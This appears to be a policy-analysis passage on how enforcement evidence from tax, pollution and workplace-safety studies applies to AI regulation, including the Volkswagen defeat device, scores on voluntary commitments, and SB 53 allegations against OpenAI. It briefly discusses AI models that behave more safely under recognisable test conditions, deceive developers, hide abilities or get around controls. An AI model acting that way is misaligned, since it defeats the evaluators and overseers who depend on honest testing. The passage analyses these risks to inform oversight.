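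Making debts more visible raised payment among people who owed less than $2,500, but had no significant effect on those who owed more. Reminders about financial penalties raised payment regardless of the size of the debt, while information about other debtors had no effect. Shame may be too weak to outweigh a large gain. Some people with larger debts may also have had no money to pay. Big AI companies seldom lack money, so the result may not predict how they would react.

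The states already knew who the debtors were and how much they owed, but an authority can't shame a developer for a violation it hasn't discovered. Publicity about one company's violation may still warn others, a possibility that studies of workplace safety have examined.

### Whether penalties weaken the sense of duty

Enforcement might do harm if it replaces a moral reason with a financial one. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. When some centres introduced a small fine, more parents came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see the extra time as something they could buy. They may also have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late.

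California's $1 million cap could have a similar effect inside a large AI developer. Before the law, a safety team might have argued that releasing a model without proper tests was simply wrong. A manager can now reply that it costs at most $1 million per violation. A first settlement for a small sum could do more damage than the cap, because every company would see how mild the consequences are.

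Dwenger and colleagues tested for this kind of crowding out in the church tax experiment and didn't find it. Audit threats had no significant effect on people who had already been paying in full or overpaying. The estimated effect on the size of their overpayments was positive, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 4 per cent unlikely. In the published paper, they therefore conclude that deterrence did not displace the motivation to comply.

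The two results are compatible because the day-care centres put a price on behaviour previously governed only by an informal understanding, whereas the church district threatened to enforce an existing legal duty. AI safety duties in California and the EU now have legal force, which makes the church tax the closer comparison. But frontier developers adopted safety frameworks voluntarily before any law required them. The church tax experiment also covered only one year of audit threats, so it can't rule out employees gradually coming to treat safety work as a matter for the legal department.

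Erich Kirchler and colleagues have argued that enforcement can strengthen voluntary compliance. Their "slippery slope" framework, set out in *Enforced versus Voluntary Tax Compliance* (2008), describes compliance as depending on the authorities' power to catch and punish evaders and on taxpayers' trust in the authorities. Either can support compliance, which falls when both are low. Authorities that catch real cheats reassure honest taxpayers that others aren't exploiting them, so trust grows along with power. But if officials treat everyone as a suspect, trust falls and they need more power to get the same compliance.

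Much of the evidence for the framework comes from surveys and from questionnaires about imaginary countries, in which people report what they would do, so it is weaker than evidence from actual payments. In the church tax data, audit threats did not clearly increase voluntary payment. Inspections could still plausibly encourage voluntary compliance among AI developers. A careful company has a lot to lose if its rivals don't test properly, and an inspection showing that they do removes one reason for it to stop testing properly itself.

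### From individual taxpayers to AI companies

There is less evidence on firms than on individuals, but it is more favourable to moral appeals. In a randomised trial with the Bulgarian tax agency, Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz found that both audit threats and moral appeals led firms to pay more payroll tax. Threats that gave a high chance of an audit raised 50 per cent more extra revenue than moral appeals. In contrast to the study in Uruguay, they concluded that neglect of the odds of an audit played only a minor part in firms' response.

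In an experiment with small firms in Slovenia, *Tax compliance and information provision* (Doerrenberg and Schmitz, 2017) found tentative evidence that a posted letter increased tax compliance. But the letter both stressed the importance of paying taxes and mentioned the likelihood of an audit, so either message could have caused the increase. Only 65 of the 270 main estimates in Antinyan and Asatryan's meta-analysis come from samples of businesses alone.

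In a small firm, the owner may read a tax authority's letter appealing to conscience, feel guilty and pay. A frontier developer has managers responsible for release dates, researchers who may have joined because they worry about AI, and investors who want a return. How much conscience affects a large company may therefore depend on who can stop a decision. Tax experiments record what a firm paid, but not whose norms determined the payment.

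Suppose, for illustration, that each employee independently has the same 21 per cent chance of obeying an unenforced rule as the church members did. If one manager decides alone whether to run a safety test, the company complies 21 per cent of the time. If any one of ten employees can insist on the test, it complies about 90 per cent of the time. If all ten must agree to fund the test, it almost never complies. The 90 per cent figure is probably far too high, because real employees influence one another and blocking a release can end someone's career. The calculation still gives a reason to let safety staff stop a release on their own authority.

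Competition could weaken even a widely shared norm. None of these experiments varied how much competition firms faced, so they don't show how quickly this might happen. The risk is greatest for companies that would comply if they expected their rivals to do the same. The British tax agency had records of who had paid, so it could tell late payers that nine out of ten people pay on time. An AI authority could truthfully make a similar claim about published safety frameworks. For internal testing, it would have only the developers' own statements, and a company that suspects its rivals of lying would have little reason to believe those statements.

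## Studies of firms under safety and environmental rules

When a factory breaks a pollution limit, researchers can measure the pollution in its smoke and waste water without relying on the factory's own reports. Studies of pollution and workplace safety can therefore compare companies' reports with their conduct more directly than most tax studies can. Like AI developers, the companies in these studies have managers, engineers and production deadlines.

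### Auditors whom the polluter chooses and pays

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports and cleaner plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

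Under the old system's safeguards, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants in the comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. For the lower price, auditors were probably skipping measurements and inventing results.

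The experiment covered 473 plants. From 2009, a random half had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund and nothing from the plant. Engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

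Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise re-checks at plants under the old system. The table compares the two systems. "Just below the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of the limit.

| Readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust: just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust: just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

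Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of dust readings as above the limit, but re-checks found that 59 per cent were. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system, so the change in their reports came from the incentives rather than from more honest firms joining the scheme.

Plants responded to the more truthful reports by cutting pollution. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. But the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, from 57 per cent, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. They had the most to fear from truthful reports, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but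 in under 10 per cent of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group influenced the estimate, and capping their readings reduces the estimated fall in pollution to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues also can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced them all together. There is some evidence that the accuracy payments mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when those payments began. The colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had run for longer than two years.

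Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's old system let industrial plants do. Its law forbids payment that depends on the result, but Gujarat's auditors had a reason to be lenient even without an explicit bonus, because they knew that lenient auditors would get more work. The re-checks in Gujarat depended on two teams being able to measure the same chimney and compare numbers. A second team could similarly rerun an AI developer's dangerous-capability test, but it would have more trouble re-checking the developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable.

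### Inspections by officials

More frequent inspections reduced pollution much less than honest audits did. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a companion experiment in which Gujarat's regulator inspected some plants twice as often and had to assign the extra visits at random. Inspectors recorded more violations, but compliance rose only slightly and average pollution hardly fell.

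The regulator's usual practice helps explain why. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, so they went mostly to plants that had little to clean up or little reason to fear a severe penalty. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, so better monitoring would have made its choices even more effective.

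This supports letting inspectors use their judgement, but only if they have something to base it on. Gujarat's officials had visited these plants for years. An AI authority starting work in 2027 will have little history to guide it, so it may need some random checks at first.

Random inspections had a clearer effect on workplace safety in California. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied inspections by the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, which picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random between 1996 and 2006. They matched 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency could have picked but didn't.

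Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections cut injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspections harmed the companies. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero but too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8 per cent.

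The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims because companies' own safety logs would have been misleading. Inspectors often find that a firm has failed to record injuries and order it to keep better logs, so the recorded number can rise even as the workplace gets safer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large American manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA, the federal safety agency, fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. AI developers could likewise report more incidents after a regulator starts enforcing the rules, and a count based on those reports would make enforcement look like a failure. The researchers could use insurance claims as an outside measure of harm, but no such measure exists for most incidents inside an AI laboratory.

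Several differences may explain why random visits worked better in California than in Gujarat. The Californian study compared one inspection with none, while the Gujarat experiment added visits to plants that the regulator already inspected. Cal/OSHA also chose firms at random only from dangerous industries. An inspector in a workshop can point out an unguarded machine that the owner overlooked, and fixing it may be cheap, whereas treating waste water costs money every day. The Californian firms were also small, single-site businesses averaging 34 employees. A frontier developer has its own safety specialists and probably needs an inspector's advice less.

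Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later confirmed the benefit by studying a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces where the most injuries were expected would have prevented nearly as many. OSHA could make such predictions only because it had data from many workplaces.

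### Publicity about a violator

None of these inspection studies measures how enforcement against one company affects others. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious violations, generally when the fine was at least $40,000, and sent them to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this threshold as a natural experiment, since workplaces fined just above it are probably similar to those fined just below it, but only those above it get a press release.

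After an OSHA press release, other workplaces improved their compliance substantially and had fewer injuries. The building magazine JLC reported that violations fell by 73 per cent among similar facilities within three miles. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release.

That number depends on assumptions about how far the news spreads, as Johnson acknowledged in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). A release can influence every similar workplace in the area. After each release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of other facilities in the same industry within 31 miles, so a modest improvement at each adds up to a large total. The effect on the workplace named in the release is less certain. In an early version of the research, Johnson (2014) found signs that that workplace also improved, but most estimates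 were statistically insignificant.

Employers seem to have complied to avoid trouble with their workers, who might demand higher pay or leave for a safer employer. The American Economic Association notes in its summary of the research that the effect could therefore be weaker where unions have declined and local newspapers have closed. AI researchers are scarce, can move to a rival and closely follow news about other laboratories, so a published finding against one developer could considerably influence the rest. However, an authority without inspectors would have few findings to publish. OSHA had already inspected the workplaces it named, and the others knew that it might inspect them too.

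### Pollution on days without measurement

Companies may also comply only while regulators are monitoring them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures fine particles in the air at more than 1,200 sites, but many take readings only every sixth day, on dates the agency publishes a year in advance. It could choose the days at random, but that would complicate work for the staff who collect and analyse the filters.

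In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on different days near sites that measured it once every six days. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on the measurement day than on the other five, a gap about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap near sites that measured daily. The gap also closed when the EPA retired a site on the six-day schedule, so the weather or another natural cycle is unlikely to explain it.

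The gap was larger than average when a violation was more likely. It exceeded 7 per cent in counties whose readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero where the air had been clean. Pollution fell on measurement days without rising on other days, so somebody seems to have made a temporary effort to reduce it when a violation was likely.

The EPA penalises counties, not individual factories, for dirty air, and Zou found evidence that local governments helped coordinate the response. On days with bad air, cities issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. They were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a measurement day. Local officials have access to air quality forecasts and operate many of the monitors. Federal regulators typically let a monitor miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in any three-month period,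 and they ignore the missing days.

Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 per cent at sites with readings every third day, too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that measuring every third day instead of every sixth would remove most of the gaming, although some sites far from any daily monitor still showed a response. Measuring daily costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day. For AI developers, the equivalent of a published calendar is a yearly audit at a known time, or an evaluation done only before a model's release. Staff could test carefully during those weeks and cut corners during the months when the company uses the model internally.

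### Volkswagen's test-recognition software

Volkswagen used software to do the same thing. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

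Regulators' routine tests didn't reveal Volkswagen's cheating for years, because the cars passed them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. They weren't looking for fraud. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it.

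California's air regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the high emissions. The company blamed technical problems and recalled almost half a million cars for a software update, but California tested them again and emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve the next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to an American settlement of up to $14.7 billion, most of it to buy back or repair cars and compensate owners. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. By 2020 the scandal had cost it more than €30 billion.

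The law had allowed civil fines of up to $37,500 per car all along, or about $18 billion for the first 482,000 American cars. Those responsible presumably thought nobody would find out. The case therefore supports the theory's emphasis on the perceived probability of detection, and is a warning against relying on large fines to deter violations that routine tests can't detect.

An AI developer could give an evaluator a model that behaves more safely under recognisable test conditions than in ordinary use. Outsiders might discover the difference after the model's release, just as the engineers in West Virginia could drive a Volkswagen on a public road, but they can't test a model that only the developer's staff use. Regulators could also refuse to approve new cars, a threat that took effect immediately, and California's AI law contains nothing similar.

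### Violations that companies report themselves

Much environmental enforcement relies on companies to measure and report their own pollution. Shimshack and Ward (2002) write that, for common water pollutants in the United States, officials visit plants frequently to check their self-reported figures but rarely impose fines, even when they detect a violation.

Kjetil Telle's *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Regulations* (2013) compared the violations that firms report with those that inspectors find. The Norwegian environmental agency had randomly assigned some firms to on-site audits and others to self-audits. The on-site audits uncovered more violations, or more serious ones. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been equally compliant, so the firms auditing themselves apparently failed to report some violations. Some of these firms may not have recognised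 their violations, since inspectors have more practice at spotting them.

Telle also found that announcing more frequent audits did not improve compliance, while an actual on-site audit improved it in the following period. The British tax audits also had a lasting effect. The announcement was less effective than most of the tax letters, which suggests that firms under regular supervision may pay little attention to a general warning.

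The United States has tried to encourage companies to report their own violations. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, a company can reduce its fine if it finds a violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. The agency waives all of the punitive part of the fine if the company found the violation through a systematic procedure for checking compliance, and 75 per cent of that part otherwise. It may still recover the money that the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations, those that caused serious harm, and those that the law required the company to monitor for, so it rewards only voluntary discoveries.

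Companies mainly used the EPA's self-audit policy, which reduces penalties for violations they disclose, to report minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA detected in its ordinary work. The disclosed violations were more likely to involve missing reports and less likely to involve actual emissions. Theory predicts this pattern if companies think they can hide their serious violations, though companies that look for problems systematically may also have fewer serious ones to disclose.

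Enforcement seems to persuade companies to disclose violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if their state gave them immunity for the violations they disclosed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), also by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that disclosed went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted their attention away from them. A company that reports itself may therefore deserve some trust, but these companies chose to disclose, and those that did may have been about to improve anyway.

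California's duty to report AI incidents is closer to the Norwegian self-audits than to the American policy. Reporting is compulsory and brings no discount, and no official visits the company to check what it left out. The Norwegian and American results both suggest that developers would report minor and already visible incidents more fully than serious hidden ones.

### Why firms comply when fines are small and rare

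In 1988 Winston Harrington, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, pointed out that American pollution regulators inspected plants infrequently and seldom fined the violators they caught, yet most plants appeared to comply most of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox. It resembles the puzzle of why people evade so little tax. If it holds for AI developers, they might comply well even with a law as lightly enforced as California's.

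Harrington's own explanation was that agencies treat companies according to their record. Suppose an agency inspects firms in good standing once in ten years on average, and puts violators on a watch list without fining them. It inspects listed firms every second year on average, fines them $1 million for a violation and takes them off the list if it finds none. A listed firm that considered only the current year would comply only if compliance cost less than the expected fine of $500,000. But complying also gives the firm a chance to get off the list and stop spending the money. If it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, it will comply while listed even at a cost of about $1.7 million a year.

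American agencies use a similar watch list under the Clean Air Act. They inspect plants classed as high-priority violators far more often than other plants, and fine them more. But in the example, the firm breaks the rule again as soon as it leaves the list, and spends only a sixth of its time on the list. If only one clean inspection in five led to removal, the firm would spend half its time on the list, but while there it would comply only if compliance cost no more than about $740,000. A watch list can get more compliance from a limited fine, but it can't by itself explain why most firms comply most of the time.

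The paradox may partly be an illusion, because much of the evidence of high compliance comes from companies' own reports. In Gujarat, ordinary audits showed about 84 per cent of readings within the limit, but the re-checks showed about 56 per cent. Nyborg and Telle (2006) questioned the paradox in Norway, where they found that minor violations were widespread but serious ones were rare. Serious violations carried a credible threat of harsh punishment, so ordinary deterrence could explain the pattern. Some companies don't comply, and Watson, in a study of surprise safety inspections, notes that they would rather risk a fine than bear the cost of complying.

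Fines may also be a small part of what violators fear. About a tenth of the plants in the Gujarat audit experiment had lost electricity or water as a punishment at least once in the previous year. Local residents can sue American polluters, and employers worry about how their workers will react to bad publicity.

A rare fine can influence many companies if they hear about it. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine against a pulp or paper mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills came to believe that the regulator had become tougher. The first penalties under the AI laws could therefore have an effect out of proportion to their size. A long period without any could convince developers that the authorities won't act.

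Regulators tend to concentrate on companies with bad records, as Harrington's explanation implies they should. However, Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, found that an extra sanction under the Clean Water Act deterred ten times as many violations when regulators directed it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones. This was because infrequent violators rarely broke the rules, so the regulator seldom had to carry out the threat, and not because they were more responsive to penalties. An AI authority that devoted all its attention to developers with known incidents would miss the chance to keep the others compliant with threats it would seldom have to carry out.

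Equipment may also help explain high compliance, but this explanation may not carry over well to AI. Once a plant has bought a filter or a treatment system, running it often costs much less than installing it, so the plant may keep complying with little supervision. Restricting access to model weights is similar, because a developer builds the controls once and then maintains them. But dangerous-capability tests take staff time and cause delays with each new model, so a developer that tested its last model properly still has a reason to skip tests on the next.

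## How AI developers have met duties that outsiders can check

Tax data and the factory studies suggest that AI developers will comply best with duties when anyone can see a violation. Several groups have scored developers on such duties, starting with promises the developers made before any law bound them.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting models' limitations. There was no penalty for breaking a commitment, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

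Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 items, each quoted word for word. A company scored one on an item if, by the end of 2024, it had itself published sufficient evidence of meeting it, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored each company and agreed on 76 per cent of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

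The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Some of that gap is probably because the promises suited some businesses better than others. For example, a company that hardly develops models has few model weights to protect.

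| Promise | Companies with sufficient public evidence | Who could see whether the company kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Report the model's capabilities | 100% | Anyone |
| Report inappropriate uses | 94% | Anyone |
| Share safety information with other companies | 56% | The other companies |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws (average of two items) | 34% | Anyone |
| Share safety information with the government | 13% | The government |
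| Test for all the risks named in the commitment | 13% | Staff and any outside testers |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 13% | Staff |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 6% | Staff |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% | Anyone |

Companies did best where publishing also helps to sell the model. Of the eight commitments, they did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. That fits the prediction that compliance is poorest where checking is hardest, but the other scores fit it only loosely. Anyone can see whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws, yet half the companies scored zero for this. Efforts to help citizens understand AI would also be easy to see, but no company earned the point for them, perhaps because the promise was so vague.

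The scoring method also makes low scores more likely where conduct is hidden. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it therefore gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing detailed security measures could help a thief. The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other actions contradicted it.

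### Safety frameworks and transparency scores

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt and publish safety frameworks. In February 2025, when the frameworks were due, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit watchdog, found that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. The test was strict, since a company could fail it even after publishing a framework.

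The record on publishing has improved since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published none, and the index recommended that the French company Mistral publish a full one. The index does not grade compliance with the Seoul commitments separately, but includes it as one of ten items in its grade for sharing information.

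The timing suggests that the new laws encouraged companies to publish, although some had already been revising their frameworks for years. Mistral is hard to explain this way, because it is subject to the EU's rules and also made the Seoul promise.

Seven experts graded the companies from A to F, weighing 37 indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three earned their best grades, between B− and B+, for sharing information. Their worst grades, D or D+, were for preparing to control models that match or exceed human abilities. The grades are the experts' opinions of each company's practices, not compliance rates.

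More companies have published frameworks, but a count of them would miss that the frameworks have become weaker in one important respect. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. AI developers under competitive pressure seem to have lawfully reduced their obligations by rewriting their promises, much as the Danish taxpayers used lawful means to reduce their tax when they faced a higher rate.

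AI developers have become less transparent about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 items, such as where training data came from, how much computing power training took and how people use the model. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

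The fall happened partly because the researchers changed the items and added companies that disclose little. Some companies also withheld information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5, but an unknown part of each drop is due to the changed items.

The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effects. Outsiders lack most of these facts, but developers could easily publish many of them, so the difficulty is getting them to do so. Companies published more about their safety tests, but often left out details outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a model was trained on the questions, its results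 may be misleading.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, concern for reputation leads them to disclose a minimum and little more. IBM, which scored 95, sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies disclosed considerably more than those that serve consumers. Business customers may demand the information before they buy.

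### Two sets of allegations against OpenAI

California's SB 53 has legally required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January 2026. The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released that February.

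OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intention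 in the model's safety report.

Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Anyone can compare the two documents and judge whether they are ambiguous. The dispute over autonomy is harder to settle from outside, since OpenAI itself says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

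Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts that even a large fine would deter little when the wording is this open to dispute. OpenAI also stood to gain from its own interpretation. In its defence, the company cited the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group, which its leaders have the power to override. The Future of Life Institute recommends in its index that OpenAI end that power.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. It sorts risks into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For three of these categories, it describes tiers from one to three, with three the most dangerous.

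That September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had assigned no tiers in the system cards, or safety reports, for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project objected especially to the lack of a loss-of-control assessment, which the older framework doesn't require.

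OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

Both sides can cite OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers for each category before it accepts a model's remaining risk, which implies that it decides which tier the model is in. But it commits to estimating risk with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It has no tier descriptions for harmful manipulation and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It promises to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", but does not explicitly promise to publish the tier.

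The missing tier numbers alone are therefore weak evidence of a violation. The Midas Project has a stronger argument about loss of control as a whole, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. If OpenAI assessed that risk, some account of the result should be public, under whatever name.

OpenAI did publish related results. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it rated all three versions of the model below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which the newer framework treats as one source of loss of control. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than the main GPT-5.6 model to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. That comparison shows an improvement, but not whether the remaining risk is high or low. A court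 would have to decide whether these results amount to the summary that the law requires.

By early December 2026 no court or regulator had announced a finding on either set of allegations. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Xinhua's account of the state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion mentions no claim under SB 53. Prosecutors may have found no violation of SB 53, may still be investigating, or may prefer laws with stronger remedies.

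### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has a longer record with a law that relies on public disclosure, Local Law 144. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, post the results online and tell applicants that they use such tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

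About five months later, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for the documents of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). The city keeps no central register, so each employer posts its report wherever it chooses. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had extensive trouble locating public audits and found 116 posted up to early November 2024.

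Some of the 95 per cent of employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software, the law may cover only one of them, depending on how much their managers trust the result. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

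Someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one in a way the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. The study calls this "null compliance". The 18 published audits would mean that 90 per cent of covered employers complied if the law covered 20 of the 391, but 9 per cent if it covered 200.

The audits that employers did post may be an unusually favourable sample. In nearly all of them, the tool selected the less favoured group at more than 80 per cent of the rate for the most favoured. A common rule of thumb treats a rate below 80 per cent as a sign of discrimination. The law does not forbid such a result, but publishing one could invite a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for withholding an audit is at most $1,500 a day, so an employer with a bad result might sensibly keep it private or decide that the law doesn't apply. An AI developer with an alarming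 safety test result has a similar reason to read its reporting duties narrowly.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

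If all 17 were real violations, the city's reviews caught about 6 per cent of them. An examination can therefore be very unlikely to find a violation, even when the duty is to post a document on a website. The city also relied on complaints to decide whom to examine, but applicants can't complain about screening software if they don't know it was used. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

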